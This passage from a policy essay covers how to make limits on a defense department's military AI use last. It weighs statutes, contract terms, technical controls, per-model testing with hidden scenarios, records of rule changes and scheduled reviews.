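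The cuts also matter for any specification with thresholds based on measured accuracy. If a rule assumes that 8 of 200 nominated buildings are civilian, somebody has to investigate strikes and keep records to find out if that number rises to 20.

### Making a limit last

A law is the hardest kind of limit for the department to remove. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are in a statute (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The board could therefore waive a department rule that every model must pass the panel's tests. But a statute still needs people to carry it out. Members of Congress have warned that the cuts to civilian protection may violate the law, which hadn't prevented the cuts (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers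 say*). Congress could help by funding the testers and requiring a yearly report of the results. It should probably put only a few red lines into law, since it can't revise details such as a minimum count of 50 phones whenever a small town needs evacuating.

Contracts can include more detail, such as a requirement that a supplier submit each new model for the panel's tests and a right for the department to reject a model that fails. But the two parties can renegotiate, and the dispute with Anthropic showed how hard the department may push. A contract also covers only one supplier, and Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the department went from one approved supplier of advanced models on its most highly classified networks to eight. The department should therefore own the specification and put the same text and tests into every contract. It could also learn from how the terms work in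 practice, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommended for AI purchases in general.

Technical limits, such as training and access controls, work even when nobody remembers the policy. But training is lost when the model is replaced, and the January strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. That is too little time to ask a panel the same questions twice, a month apart. Only the fourth test has to be repeated for each model, though, because a new model doesn't change what officials want. Testers could run it in days if they already had a finished set of scenarios, some of them hidden from suppliers. If the new model fails, the agency can keep the old one for the affected tasks.

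Someone also has to be in charge of the testing. The June 2026 national security memorandum made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum did not name an office to provide that evidence or direct any funding to the work.

Recording who may change the firm rules is just as important as recording who may adjust the settings. In the location example, a change to the protest rule could require the Secretary's signature and notice to Congress. The record of each change should include the old and new wording, the reason and the approver's name. It should also cover changes to definitions, because redefining "protest" to exclude unlicensed gatherings would weaken the rule without changing its text. An inspector general could keep a copy, but Allam reports that the administration has fired inspectors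 general, so a congressional committee should have one too.

Finally, the specification needs a date for its next review, a named person who must convene it, and a list of events that trigger an earlier one, such as a new law, a serious error or a new kind of task. A yearly review could repeat the second test with newly drawn officials to show whether opinion in the department has changed. Organizers should also ask the original panel what should happen if nobody holds the review. Red lines could stay in force. Reverting to stricter thresholds would protect civilians from outdated error rates but could leave missile batteries undetected, so officials should choose the fallback for each rule in advance.
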